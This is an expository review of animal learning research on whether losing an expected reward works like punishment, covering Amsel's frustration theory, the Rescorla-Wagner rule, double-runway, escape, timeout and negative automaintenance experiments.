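# Is Losing an Expected Reward the Same as Being Punished? The Evidence from Animal Learning

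## What it would mean for a missing reward to equal a punisher

A hungry rat has learned to run to a cup for food, and one day finds the cup empty. Another rat runs to the same cup and receives an electric shock through the floor. Both rats will probably run more slowly the next day. Since the 1950s, researchers who study animal learning have disagreed about whether losing an expected reward is itself a punishment, like the shock, or only removes the rat's reason to run.

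### The terms

A reward, or appetitive reinforcer, is an event an animal will work to obtain, such as food for a hungry rat. A punisher, or aversive event, is one an animal will work to end or avoid, and that suppresses the responses that produce it. Electric shock is the usual laboratory example.

Animals also learn about signals. *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001) describes the standard arrangement, in which a tone comes before food and, after some pairings, the animal salivates at the tone. The tone is the conditioned stimulus (CS), a signal that gains its effect through learning, and the food is the unconditioned stimulus (US), the event the tone comes to signal. Shock can also serve as a US. A CS that predicts a US is an excitor, appetitive if the US is food and aversive if it is shock. A CS that predicts the absence of a US that the animal would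 otherwise expect is an inhibitor. If a tone alone brings food but the tone together with a light brings none, the light becomes an appetitive inhibitor. The adjective names the missing US, so an appetitive inhibitor signals no food and is presumably unwelcome, while an aversive inhibitor signals safety.

Extinction is the procedure of repeatedly presenting a CS without its US, or of leaving a response unrewarded. The term also refers to the decline in responding that follows. R. Frederick Westbrook, in *An appetitive conditioned stimulus enhances fear acquisition and impairs fear extinction*, points out that extinguished fear can return, for instance after time passes or in a different place. Some of the original association must therefore survive alongside whatever the animal learned during extinction, so the decline does not mean that the animal has forgotten.

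A rat sitting in a bare box receives no food, but it has not lost any, because nothing there has ever predicted food. In *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of a century of research, Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026) explain that psychologists coined the title's term to distinguish the absence or reduction of an expected reward from such plain nonreward. Reward omission, as used here, requires cues that have predicted the reward. Researchers disagree about whether omission is like shock, but nobody argues that plain nonreward is.

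### When something counts as a punisher

Researchers in the 1960s found it hard to define a punisher. Richard Solomon's *Punishment*, a 1963 lecture published in 1964, gave a working definition with two parts. A punishment is a noxious stimulus that an animal will learn new responses to end (escape) or prevent (avoidance). The animal will also reject it when the alternative is no stimulus at all. Solomon's illustration was a six-foot alley with an electrifiable floor. If the shock starts as the gate rises and stops only when the rat reaches the goal box, the rat soon learns to run. If the experimenter delays the shock by five seconds, the rat usually learns to run fast enough to avoid it.

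This definition leaves out suppression, which most people take to be the purpose of punishment. In *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, Russell Church (1963) asked why psychologists did not define a punishment as a stimulus that suppresses behavior. He saw no logical objection, but the suppressive effects varied too much from one experiment to the next, while the effects of letting an animal escape were far more reliable.

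In Solomon's survey, the effect of a shock depends on both its strength and its timing. As the shock rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, its effect on a rewarded response changes from arousal alone to temporary suppression, then partial suppression, and finally suppression with no visible recovery. The weakest shocks can even act as a cue for reward. A few shocks during eating can lead a cat to starve itself, but a cat that has learned that shock signals food may start eating within five seconds of a shock.

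Solomon's two-part test is therefore a better criterion than suppression, though Church's caution applies to it too. Church doubted that the weakest shock that suppresses a response is also the weakest that causes fear or supports escape, and he noted that few experimenters had checked whether their punishers would produce escape learning. Whether something is a punisher may depend on whether one measures suppression, fear or escape.

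In the second part of the test, the animal chooses between the punisher and no stimulus, but an empty cup is already, physically, no stimulus. The fair comparison is therefore between a place where cues for food are followed by nothing and a place where the animal never had any reason to expect food. Omission passes the test if a rat will learn a new response to get away from the first place. It proves little if the rat merely stops running to the cup, since an animal with nothing to gain has no reason to run. The test also has to present omission and shock separately. In another of Solomon's illustrations, the experimenter trains a hungry rat to run for food, then turns on shock in the alley and goal box and takes the food away. The rat quickly stays in the start box. This shows a rat learning not to run, but it can't be used to compare omission with shock, because the rat meets both at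 once.

The textbook terms "positive punishment" and "negative punishment" refer only to what the experimenter did and the resulting fall in responding. In positive punishment, a response adds something, such as a shock. In negative punishment, it takes something away, as when a lever press switches off a food dispenser for a minute. The shared word "punishment" does not show that losing food is a way of being punished, because responding would also fall if the animal were indifferent to the loss and had merely stopped earning anything.

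It can even be unclear whether a procedure adds something or takes something away. *Timeout from Reinforcement* (Hackenberg and Defulio, 2007) discusses timeout, a signaled period in which the usual rewards are unavailable. A pigeon that pecks to postpone a timeout also prolongs its access to food, so one can say either that it is avoiding something bad or that it is obtaining something good. Hackenberg and Defulio think this ambiguity is inevitable, because a timeout is aversive only in relation to the conditions it interrupts. In *Is time-out from positive reinforcement an aversive event?*, Leitenberg (1965) reviewed the experiments on that question and concluded that timeout could be aversive in at least some circumstances. Four decades later, Hackenberg and Defulio still saw no satisfactory account of which circumstances those were.

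### Four senses of equivalence

The question is difficult partly because "equivalent" can mean several things, and people who disagree about omission and shock do not always have the same meaning in mind.

The weakest claim is that a missing reward and a punisher have the same effect on behavior. An animal does less of whatever led to an empty food cup, just as it does less of whatever led to a shock. This is easy to test but, for the reasons just given, does not establish much.

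A stronger claim is that omission puts the animal into the same motivational state as shock. Abram Amsel's frustration theory, which holds that omission has an unlearned aversive effect, is a claim of this kind. *Affective Valence Regulates Associative Competition in Pavlovian Conditioning* (Laurent, Westbrook and Balleine, 2022) describes a common view that a US has a sensory component, such as the taste of a pellet or the sting of a current, and an affective component, which is either appetitive or aversive. Motivational equivalence concerns only the affective component, so omission and shock need not produce the same sensations.

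Another claim is that the two events are interchangeable in learning about cues, so that a cue for missing food can replace a cue for shock when the animal learns about a further cue. This possibility follows from Jerzy Konorski's theory of opposed appetitive and aversive systems. The last claim is that the same neurons respond in the same way to a missing reward and to a punisher. Much of the human evidence is poorly suited to testing this claim because, as Green and colleagues observe, many brain-imaging studies have treated trials without reward as a neutral baseline for trials with reward, which blurs the difference between omission and punishment.

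Any of these can be true while another is false. A rat that has just eaten its fill also stops pressing for food, so the same behavior can come from very different states. The same state can also produce opposite behavior. Church cites experiments in which a signal for shock made animals respond less for food, and others in which such a signal made them respond more often in ways they had learned to avoid shock. The animals were presumably afraid in both cases. Learning about cues might require only a number for how far the outcome fell short of expectation, and two events could have that number but little else in common. Some neurons might track the number and so respond alike to the empty cup and the shock, while others respond only to the shock.

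### One error, two outcomes

There is an exact version of that number. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule for how the strength of a cue changes from one trial to the next. Pearce and Bouton call theirs the most influential theory of associative learning. In a slightly simplified notation the rule is:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a cue, roughly how strongly it predicts the US, and ΔV is the change in that strength on one trial. The learning rates α and β lie between 0 and 1; α depends on how noticeable the cue is and β on the US. λ is the most strength the US can support. A larger US has a larger λ, and on a trial without the US, λ is 0. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The term in brackets is therefore the outcome received minus the outcome predicted, which is the prediction error.

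Earlier theories had compared λ with the strength of each cue on its own. Comparing it with the sum, ΣV, explains why cues compete. If a tone already fully predicts a shock, and the experimenter adds a light and gives the same shock, ΣV is already about equal to λ, so the error is near 0 and the rat learns almost nothing about the light. Leon Kamin had found this effect, called blocking, in the late 1960s. The sum also explains inhibitors. Suppose a tone has a strength of 1 as a signal for food, a new light has a strength of 0, and no food follows when the two are presented together. The error is 0 − 1 = −1, so the light's strength falls below 0 and it becomes an inhibitor.

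Food and shock can be put on one scale, with food at +1, shock at −1 and nothing at 0. Suppose one rat has learned that a cue predicts food, so the cue has a value of +1. When the food stops coming, the error on the first trial is 0 − 1 = −1. Another rat gets a shock after a neutral cue with a value of 0, so the error is −1 − 0 = −1. On this scale, the missing food and the unexpected shock are equally bad surprises.

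What happens next depends on repetition. With a combined learning rate (αβ) of 0.2 for both rats, the rule gives these values:

| Trial | Food cue, food omitted | Error | Neutral cue, shock delivered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.36 | −0.64 |
| 6 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| 11 | 0.11 | −0.11 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
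| In the long run | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If both rats learn at the same rate, their errors match on every trial, so the errors alone can't show which rat is receiving the shocks. A real rat might learn faster from one event than from the other, since β varies with the US. Even when the errors match, the cues end with different values. The food cue settles at 0, the value of a cue that has never predicted anything, while the shock cue settles at −1. Omitting food is bad only while the rat still expects food, and repeated omission removes that expectation, whereas a shock is bad without any earlier expectation.

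The bottom row also shows that prediction error cannot fully explain what makes something a punisher. A rat will run to escape a fully predicted shock, even though that shock produces no prediction error.

Omission can have a lasting effect if the tone alone keeps bringing food while the tone with the light never does. The tone's value then stays near +1, and the light's value falls until the two sum to 0, which puts the light at −1. The shock cue in the table has the same value, although this rat has never received a shock. If the single scale is right, a cue for missing food and a cue for shock can become equivalent for learning.

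But the single scale is an assumption that was not part of the original model, which treats each US separately. In that model, food and shock each have their own positive λ, and a cue has separate strengths as a signal for each. The missing food gives an error of −1 in the prediction of food, and the unexpected shock gives an error of +1 in the prediction of shock. The two errors have opposite signs and concern different outcomes. Theorists can introduce a single scale just by writing reinforcement as one number. *Lecture 9*, a set of teaching slides by Jochen Braun (2020), gives the rule in this form, with reinforcement as a scalar r, the prediction as v and the error as r − v. If r can be negative, food and shock lie on the same scale.

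Experimenters can test whether reward and punishment share one scale by presenting a food cue together with a new cue and then shocking the rat. If the food cue has a value of +1 and the shock −1, the error on a single scale is −1 − 1 = −2. This is twice what it would be without the food cue, so the new cue should become more frightening. On separate scales, the food cue doesn't predict anything about shock, so its presence should make no difference. Westbrook uses single-scale reasoning, adding the omission of the expected sucrose to the delivery of the unexpected shock to get one especially large error.

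Evidence for the larger error would not show how the animal computes it. Laurent and colleagues set out two possibilities. The brain might place appetitive and aversive predictions on a common continuum with opposite signs. Or it might have several specific systems, for hunger, thirst, pain and illness, with excitatory and inhibitory links that together make them act like a continuum. In 2022 they found little evidence to decide between the two, so a rat could learn as if food and shock were +1 and −1 even if its brain had no such scale.

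## Rats that run faster after an empty goal box

An animal could use a prediction error to correct its expectations without minding the loss. Amsel thought that rats did mind, and in the early 1950s he looked for a way to measure their frustration.

### Two alleys in a row

Amsel recalled in *The Origin of the “Frustration Effect”* (1991) that the theory came before the experiment. His first conference paper, in 1951, was about why animals stop responding in extinction. Clark Hull, a leading learning theorist of the time, had attributed the decline to a fatigue-like reluctance to repeat a response and a learned tendency not to make it. Amsel added the anticipation of frustration as another cause. He then needed evidence that frustration existed. He could easily define its cause, reward omission, but had no measure of the reaction.

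Amsel's solution was to add a second runway to the end of the first. He and Jacqueline Roussel, an undergraduate at Newcomb College in New Orleans, trained hungry rats to run down the first runway to a goal box, eat, then run down the second to another goal box and eat again. Once the rats expected food in both boxes, Amsel and Roussel left the first box empty on a random half of the trials but always put food in the second. The rats ran faster in the second runway after finding the first box empty than after eating there, and this difference became known as the frustration effect.

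Faster running after an empty goal box is compatible with the empty box being something like a punishment. A punisher suppresses the response that leads to it, and Amsel timed the response that came afterwards. In the original interpretation, as Green and colleagues explain it, the food in the second box already gave the rat a reason to run, and frustration added to that motivation.

### Frustration theory step by step

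In *Precis of Frustration Theory*, Amsel (1994) set out the theory that grew from this experiment. It starts from the claim that a rat that keeps finding food at the end of an alley comes to expect food when it sees the alley, and that this expectation makes it run. Following Hull, Amsel treated the expectation as a conditioned response to the alley's cues, so the theory does not require the rat to think consciously about food.

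When the rat then finds no food, it has an unlearned, temporary aversive reaction called primary frustration. A smaller or later reward than usual can also cause this reaction, which depends on how far the outcome falls short of the expectation. This shortfall is close to the negative prediction error of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Daly and Daly combined this rule with Amsel's theory in a mathematical model in 1982, according to *How it all began*, Texas Christian University's timeline of frustration research. In Amsel's theory, besides correcting the expectation, the shortfall energizes whatever the rat is doing and produces an internal sensation that can become a cue.

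With repetition, the sights and smells that accompany the empty box begin to trigger a learned form of the reaction, called anticipatory frustration. This happens near the goal at first and later farther back in the alley, before the rat knows whether there is food. Primary frustration passes quickly, but the anticipatory form lasts, at least in that situation. Anticipatory frustration makes the rat hesitate or turn away, which competes with running. This is the part of the theory that resembles punishment, because the rat slows down on its way to a place where it has been disappointed.

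If the alley still sometimes leads to food, the rat may keep running despite its anticipatory frustration, and on some of those runs it eats. The sensation of frustration, which used to make the rat hesitate, then becomes a cue to keep going. Amsel called this counterconditioning because food now follows a cue previously associated with no food. He did not think it was inevitable, since a rat might instead stay in conflict, or learn to avoid the alley and give up sooner.

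### Why occasional reward makes animals persist

After food stops for good, rats that had found it on only some trials keep running longer than rats that had found it on every trial. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. It is hard to explain with any theory in which food simply strengthens a response. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, for instance, an alley that always leads to food has a higher value than one that sometimes does, so rats should take longer to stop running in it.

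In his last step, Amsel explains the difference by proposing that both rats come to anticipate frustration when extinction begins, but only the rat with occasional rewards has already learned to run in that state. In one kind of experiment he cites, the same rats always found food in a black alley but only sometimes in a white one. When the food stopped, they kept running longer in both alleys than rats that had always found food in each. Amsel's view is that anticipatory frustration feels the same in either alley, so a rat that has learned to run despite it in the white alley also does so in the black one.

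E. J. Capaldi explained persistence without assuming an unpleasant state. In *The sequential view*, Capaldi (1994) traced his theory to cases in which performance depended on the order of rewarded and unrewarded trials. In his account, the rat starts each trial remembering the outcome of the last one. If it finds nothing on one trial and food on the next, it has run to food while remembering an empty box, and that memory becomes a cue for running. In extinction, every trial leaves the rat with the same memory, so it keeps running. A rat that always found food in training never learned this cue, so it lacks this reason to continue.

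In both theories, nonreward becomes a cue to run because food has followed it. Amsel described the cue as an unpleasant anticipation that has built up over many trials, while Capaldi described it as a memory of the last trial, which need not be unpleasant.

Some of the evidence in Amsel's review favors a lasting disposition over a brief memory. In one experiment, rats trained with three days between trials still showed persistence after a long break and a further series of trials with constant reward. A memory that faded within minutes couldn't explain that, but Capaldi thought that memories of nonreward could last much longer. When rewarded and unrewarded trials alternate 8 seconds apart, 11-day-old rat pups can learn to run quickly on the rewarded trials and slowly on the others, which requires remembering the last outcome. Yet partial reward does not make pups persistent until they are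 about 12 to 14 days old. Remembering the last trial may therefore not be enough to produce persistence, but pups' memory also improves with age, so Capaldi could explain the delay that way.

Leon Festinger, known for the theory of cognitive dissonance, proposed that the empty box becomes more attractive. Amsel (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summarizes Festinger's idea as rats coming "to love that for which they have suffered." This would explain why rats persist even if they don't dislike the box, so persistence alone can't show that they do.

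Persistence and faster running may also not have the same cause. Staddon (1970), in *Temporal Effects of Reinforcement*, pointed to experiments in which the sedative amobarbital abolished the effect of partial reward on persistence but left the frustration effect unchanged. He thought this was a serious problem for a theory whose main virtue was explaining both by the same cause. A defender could reply that the drug blocks anticipatory frustration but not primary frustration. The theory would then fit the results, but the frustration effect would not be evidence for anticipatory frustration, the learned part of the theory.

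### Perhaps food slows the rat

A simpler problem with the basic double-runway comparison is that the rats may have run faster after an empty box than after food because food slowed them down. In 1957 John Seward and his colleagues suggested that a rat that has just eaten is temporarily less hungry. Amsel and Roussel had briefly discussed the possibility themselves. Stout, Boughner and Papini (2003) point out in *Reexamining the frustration effect in rats* that Amsel and Roussel's design could never exclude it, because it compares the same rats only after food and after its omission.

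In 1959, Allan Wagner tried to supply the missing baseline by adding a control group of rats that never found food in the first goal box and so had no reason to expect it. Rats that sometimes found food there ran faster than the control group after an omission and at about the same speed after food. Frustration therefore seems to have sped the rats up, while food slowed them little. But later experiments with the same control did not always agree, and most researchers dropped the control and cited Wagner's result instead. Staddon also doubted that the control was fair, since rats that never find food in the first box run toward it more slowly to begin with.

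Staddon's own proposal, which does not rely on hunger, is that whatever replaces food has the same kind of aftereffect as food, but weaker. On a fixed-interval schedule, in which the first response after a set time earns food, pigeons learn to pause after eating and then peck faster and faster. If the experimenter occasionally replaces the food with a brief blackout, the birds peck more in the next interval than they do after food. If the experimenter gives neither food nor blackout, they keep pecking at an even higher rate. The blackout must therefore slow them down, but less than food does, even though the extra pecking after it looks like a frustration effect. On this account, an empty goal box would slow a rat slightly, and a full one would slow it more.

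This leads to the unusual prediction that if food makes an animal respond faster afterwards, the animal should respond more slowly after omission than after food. Staddon tested this with five pigeons. During the first minute after food, pecking could earn more grain. After that, the birds had to stop pecking for at least ten seconds to get any. They learned to peck quickly just after eating and then slow down. After food earned by not pecking, they pecked about 71 times a minute on average, compared with about 36 after a blackout that replaced the food. In the second test, the figures were about 69 and 13.

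A simple theory of frustration predicts more pecking after the blackout. One could object that frustration energizes whatever the bird is doing, and that the bird was refraining from pecking. Staddon answered that the birds pecked more after the blackout than just before it, so the blackout had not strengthened their tendency to refrain.

Staddon was less successful in explaining the results with rats. In two experiments by Peckham and Amsel, one first goal box usually held 8 pellets and another usually held 2. Frustration theory predicts that rats will run faster when 8 pellets are missing than when 2 are. The first experiment found no reliable difference, but the second, which used essentially the same method, found one. Staddon admitted that his account could not explain the second result without an ad hoc change, though he found enough oddities in the data to remain unconvinced. He also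 noted that the frustration effect in the double runway is usually less than 10 percent of the baseline speed, so a little slowing after food would be enough to produce it.

Staddon suggested using shock to decide the matter. Rats would learn to run to a first goal box containing food and a mild shock. The experimenter would then omit only the food on some trials, and both the food and the shock on others. If omission and shock both energize the rat by being unpleasant, it should run fastest when the food is missing and the shock is present. On Staddon's account, the rat should run at least as fast when both are missing, because fewer events remain to slow it down. He had no results to report.

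### Making the omission a surprise

If frustration is a reaction to a broken expectation, the frustration effect should depend on whether the rat expects food. Amsel and Ward tested this in 1965 by giving rats one signal in the first alley when the goal box held food and another when it was empty. According to Stout and colleagues, the rats ran slowly at first and showed no frustration effect. The effect appeared once the rats were running quickly to both signals, and it disappeared as they learned which signal meant an empty box.

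The difference between the two kinds of trial vanished as training went on. Hunger can't easily explain this, since a rat that has just eaten is no less full late in training than early on. It also seems hard to explain on Staddon's account. As a rat learns to tell the empty box from a full one, the empty box should have a weaker aftereffect and slow the rat less, so the difference should grow.

Later experimenters also matched the amount of food that different groups received. Dudley and Papini (1997), in *Amsel's frustration effect*, used a Pavlovian procedure, in which the experimenter delivers food whatever the rat does, so every rat could get the same food at the same rate. One group received a signal before the food, which made the omission of food unexpected, and these rats touched a lever more after an omission. A control group received the same rewards without a signal and showed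 no increase. If eating alone caused the increase, both groups should have shown it. Dudley (1994), in *Pavlovian performance following unexpected reward omissions*, had already reported a similar effect while controlling the amount and distribution of food. The effect disappeared when the gap between the omission and the next opportunity to respond grew from 10 to 80 seconds.

The time between trials also affects whether surprise makes a difference. In Stout's dissertation, *Aftereffects of surprising nonreward on operant performance of rats and pigeons* (2001), rats with only 2 seconds between trials responded more after omission than after food, whether or not they could predict the omission. With 30 seconds between trials, the difference was larger for rats that could not predict the omission than for rats that had a light to warn them.

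Stout and colleagues then tried to separate the two possible causes by varying the time between an outcome and the rat's next chance to respond. They built a version of the double runway in a Skinner box, a chamber with a lever and a food dispenser. In the first part of each trial, pressing the lever earned a pellet half the time, at random. The lever then withdrew, and when it came back, pressing always earned food eventually. The experimenters counted presses in the first five seconds after the lever came back.

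If omission temporarily excites a rat, pressing after an omission should fall as the gap gets longer. If eating temporarily slows the rat, pressing after food should rise. Eight rats gave these averages:

| Gap before the lever returned | Presses per minute after omission | Presses per minute after food |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 39.1 | 20.0 |
| 20 seconds | 31.1 | 31.0 |

The difference disappeared because pressing fell after omission and rose after food. Stout and colleagues concluded that both causes can contribute, as do Green and colleagues in their review. The fall after omission is also evidence against Staddon's account, at least for rats. If an empty food cup only slowed them less than food does, pressing should have recovered as the slowing wore off.

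These results are somewhat uncertain. In the first experiment, the fall after omission was statistically significant, but the larger rise after food was not. A second experiment again found a significant fall, but it used the same eight rats. A third, with twenty new rats, found a significant rise after food but no significant fall after omission. When its trials came 2 seconds apart, pressing after omission barely changed with the gap. Stout and colleagues suggest that a rat that ate a few seconds ago still has the food in mind, which reduces the next disappointment. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

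In similar experiments with pigeons, the same laboratory found that the whole effect came from slower responding after food, so Staddon could be right about pigeons but wrong about rats. Stout and colleagues raise the possibility that only mammals react emotionally to surprising nonreward, but they also cite Herbert Terrace's report that pigeons flap their wings during nonreward and stop once they have learned to expect it.

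### What faster running can show

The matched groups make it likely that unexpectedly omitting a reward energizes rats under some conditions. That doesn't make the omission a punisher, since the weakest shocks in Solomon's survey also aroused animals without suppressing any behavior.

Other states can also make an animal respond faster. Rats that find food only sometimes may leave the start box faster than rats that always find it. Amsel's theory attributes this to anticipatory frustration, but Green and colleagues note that uncertainty may instead make the rats want the reward more. They also describe a burst of responding when food first stops. This burst disappears in rats without adrenal glands, which produce important stress hormones. That suggests stress is involved, but it does not show that a rat would work to avoid the omission of food.

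Even Amsel, who was sure that frustration was aversive, rejected the claim that "fear equals frustration." He thought both disrupt behavior and can contribute to learned persistence, but these similarities fall far short of full motivational equivalence.

The double runway can't show whether losing an expected reward is the same as being punished, because the second alley leads both away from the empty box and toward food. A rat that runs faster there might be trying to get away from the box or might be more eager to eat. It also learned to run down that alley when both boxes held food, so the run is not the new escape response that Solomon's test requires.

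## Whether missing food does the work of shock

A better test would put no food at the end of the escape route. If a rat still learns a new response that takes it away from an empty cup, eagerness for food can't explain why it leaves.

### Escaping from an empty cup

In an experiment Allan Wagner published in 1963, rats could jump over a hurdle to get away from a cue that had accompanied the omission of food. They jumped faster than control rats, for which the cue had never accompanied omission. However, in *Effects of number of CS-US pairings on the strength of conditioned frustration*, Senkowski and Vogel (1976) point out that the first group did not speed up from trial to trial, and that the difference arose because the control rats slowed down.

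If escaping the cue had relieved Wagner's rats, they should have improved with practice, as rats escaping shock do. His result showed that the cue could keep a rat moving, but not that the rat gained anything by leaving.

Helen Daly then changed the procedure by first feeding hungry rats in the start box of a hurdle apparatus until they expected food there. She then put them in the same box with no food and a distinctive cue, and let them jump into an adjacent box, which ended the cue. This time the rats did get faster. They might have been escaping the box rather than the cue, so in 1969 Daly included a group that never saw the cue. Those rats also learned to jump, but not as well. Apparently the rats learned to escape the box where they used to find food, and the cue gave them a further reason to leave.

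Senkowski and Vogel used Daly's method to test whether learned frustration grows with the number of pairings, as learned fear does. Over three days they put each hungry rat in a white start box 45 times, with 20 seconds of access to wet mash each time. They then put some rats in the box another 10 or 20 times, for 10 seconds each, with an empty cup, while other rats skipped this stage. There were six groups of 15 rats. Three had a 40-watt lamp as the cue, and the other three never saw it. After collecting the data, they added a seventh group of 15, which had 40 placements with the lamp and the empty cup over two days.

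In the test, the rat sat in the start box with an empty cup until the experimenter raised a door. In the lamp groups, the lamp came on as the door opened and went off when the rat jumped the hurdle into a gray box. Each rat had 15 trials a day for two days.

| Placements with empty cup | Lamp groups, first day | Lamp groups, second day | Groups without the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sped up | Sped up further and ended fastest | Some improvement over the two days |
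| 10 | Sped up | Slowed down | Slowed down |
| 20 | Sped up | Slowed down | Slowed down |
| 40 | No sign of learning | Usually slowest | Not tested |

On the first day, the lamp groups' average speed rose with the number of pairings up to 20 and was lower after 40. A simple curve that rises and then falls accounted for about 77 percent of the variation between the groups. But the rise from 0 to 20 was not statistically reliable by itself, so the curve depends heavily on the group that Senkowski and Vogel added later.

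The rats might also have been escaping from a bright light they disliked. Senkowski and Vogel argued against this because the group with 40 pairings did not learn to jump, and because the lamp made no difference on the first few test trials. Neither point rules it out, because the rats with 40 pairings had also had the most time to get used to the lamp, and the rats that first saw it during the test ended up jumping fastest. Senkowski and Vogel argued that this last group had learned to associate the lamp with frustration during the test, when the cup was empty. A group that saw the lamp in a box that had never contained food would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

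Daly's rats and most of the lamp groups learned a new response that took them away from a place where they had lost food. This is good evidence that omitting an expected reward can meet the escape part of Solomon's test, at least for a while.

### Why forty pairings failed

Senkowski and Vogel explained the failure after 40 pairings by proposing that an empty cup frustrates a rat only while the rat still expects food, and that each empty cup weakens this expectation. The first few placements therefore paired the lamp with strong frustration, and later ones with less and less. Eventually the rat hardly expected food when the lamp came on, so the frustration that the lamp had come to evoke began to extinguish.

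A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that frustration on each trial equals the rat's remaining expectation of food, and that each empty cup then reduces this expectation by 5 percent. Suppose also that the frustration evoked by the lamp moves 5 percent of the way toward the frustration on that trial. After n pairings, the frustration evoked by the lamp is:

F = 0.05 × n × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

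The last column of the table gives the corresponding fear if each pairing used a shock that was equally bad every time.

| Pairings | Remaining expectation of food | Frustration evoked by the lamp | Fear evoked by the lamp if shock replaced omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

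The 5 percent rate puts the peak at about 20 pairings, and a different rate would move it, so the table illustrates the explanation but isn't evidence for it. Frustration rises and then falls, while fear keeps rising toward its maximum, whatever the exact rate.

The groups without the lamp fit this explanation fairly well. The rats that had already found the cup empty 10 or 20 times did not learn to leave the box. The only group that showed any learning first found the cup empty during the test. Those rats usually left the box in much less than 10 seconds, so they had less time to learn that the food was gone for good.

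Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, by contrast, the lamp should remain an inhibitor. The box starts with a strength of 1 as a signal for food, and the lamp starts at 0. If both change at the same rate in response to each error, the box falls to 0.5 and the lamp to −0.5. Their strengths then add up to 0, so further empty cups produce no error and neither strength changes. A cue could therefore continue to signal the absence of food after it had stopped frustrating the rat. If the failure after 40 pairings is real, it is a reason to distinguish a cue's ability to signal the absence of food from its ability to frustrate.

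### Timeout as a penalty

An experimenter who wants to keep punishing an animal by withholding food has to keep feeding it at other times, so that it continues to expect food. Timeout meets this condition because the food always comes back. Hackenberg and Defulio cite several experiments in which animals escaped from signals for periods when food still came, but infrequently.

Timeout can also suppress a response. Hackenberg and Defulio describe an experiment by Kaufman and Baron (1968) in which rats pressed a lever for food and some presses led to a timeout. The rats pressed less, even though they got less food as a result. Rats trying only to get as much food as possible should have kept pressing, so the timeout seems to have done more than reduce the amount of food they got.

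Kaufman and Baron also varied how hungry the rats were. The timeout suppressed pressing least in the hungriest rats, even though they might be expected to mind losing access to food the most. An earlier experiment with shock had found the same pattern. Hackenberg and Defulio infer that timeout, like shock, acts directly on the punished response rather than changing how well the food works as a reward. But a hungrier rat has more reason to press, and this could hide any increase in its dislike of the timeout.

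Other results depend strongly on what the timeout interrupts. In 1977, Solnick, Rincover and Peterson used timeout with a child who had tantrums, and the tantrums increased. The timeouts gave the child a chance to self-stimulate, and they worked as punishment only when the experimenters prevented this. With another child, timeouts at first increased spitting and self-injury. They became more effective when the periods between them included new toys and more attention from the therapist.

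In both cases, the timeout worked better when it took more away from the child. Shock is unpleasant even if the experimenter hasn't provided something pleasant first.

Warnings of shock and of missing food can also have opposite effects. Behaviorist Book Club's *Conditioned acceleration and conditioned suppression in pigeons*, a short summary of a 1966 experiment by Leitenberg, reports that pigeons stopped pecking for food during a signal for shock but pecked faster during a signal for timeout. The faster pecking could be a sensible response to a coming period without food. If so, the birds treated the timeout as a loss but did not behave as if they feared it.

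Pietras and Hackenberg (2000) tested whether pigeons would work to postpone a timeout when doing so earned them no extra food. Pecking moved the timeout later in the trial but did not cancel it. The birds kept pecking, even in conditions where this made the timeout longer and substantially reduced how often they received food. Hackenberg and Defulio note that pecking also brought the next food sooner, so the birds may have been choosing earlier food over more food. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence that they disliked the timeout.

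Leitenberg's review called for experiments to identify what makes a timeout aversive. According to Hackenberg and Defulio, this research never fully developed, although timeout became the most widely used behavioral technique in classrooms, homes and clinics. Timeout clearly works as a penalty in many of these settings, but several explanations could account for this.

### Pigeons that peck away their food

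Some pigeons keep making a response that deprives them of food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes the discovery behind this result. Brown and Jenkins lit a small disk, called a key, shortly before giving pigeons grain. In this procedure, called autoshaping, the birds did not have to do anything to get the grain, but 68 of 70 pecked the key at some point during 160 trials.

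In 1969, Williams and Williams added a penalty. If the pigeon pecked the lit key, the light went off and no grain came, but if it didn't peck, it got the grain as usual. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that most of the birds pecked less than they otherwise would have but never stopped, and so lost considerable food. Only one bird collected more than 90 percent of the available grain. This persistent pecking is called negative automaintenance.

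These birds kept pecking, which is surprising if missing food punishes as shock does. They may have pecked because turning off the light was itself rewarding. Schwartz tested this in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking* by leaving the light on after a peck while still canceling the food. Pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66 percent of trials, so the light going off can't fully explain the pecking.

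The birds were able to learn what pecking did. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared a red key, on which pecks canceled the food, with a white key, on which they had no effect. They matched how often food followed the two keys and found that the birds were sensitive to the difference, although they did not stop pecking. Williams and Williams had also given birds a second lit key, on which pecks did not cancel the food. The birds came to prefer it, and when the experimenters reversed the keys' roles without signaling the change, the birds switched.

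Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, distinguished short pecks from long ones and found that only the frequency of long pecks depended on their consequences. They proposed that short pecks are part of a pigeon's normal way of feeding, and that food increases them directly. If the birds in the omission procedure were mostly making short pecks, their persistence would be weak evidence of how unpleasant it is to lose food.

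It is also unclear how persistent pigeons are. Sanabria and colleagues, in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), estimated that pecking eventually fell close to the rate expected without any food-related training. In their procedure, unlike the original, the light stayed on for a fixed time after a peck.

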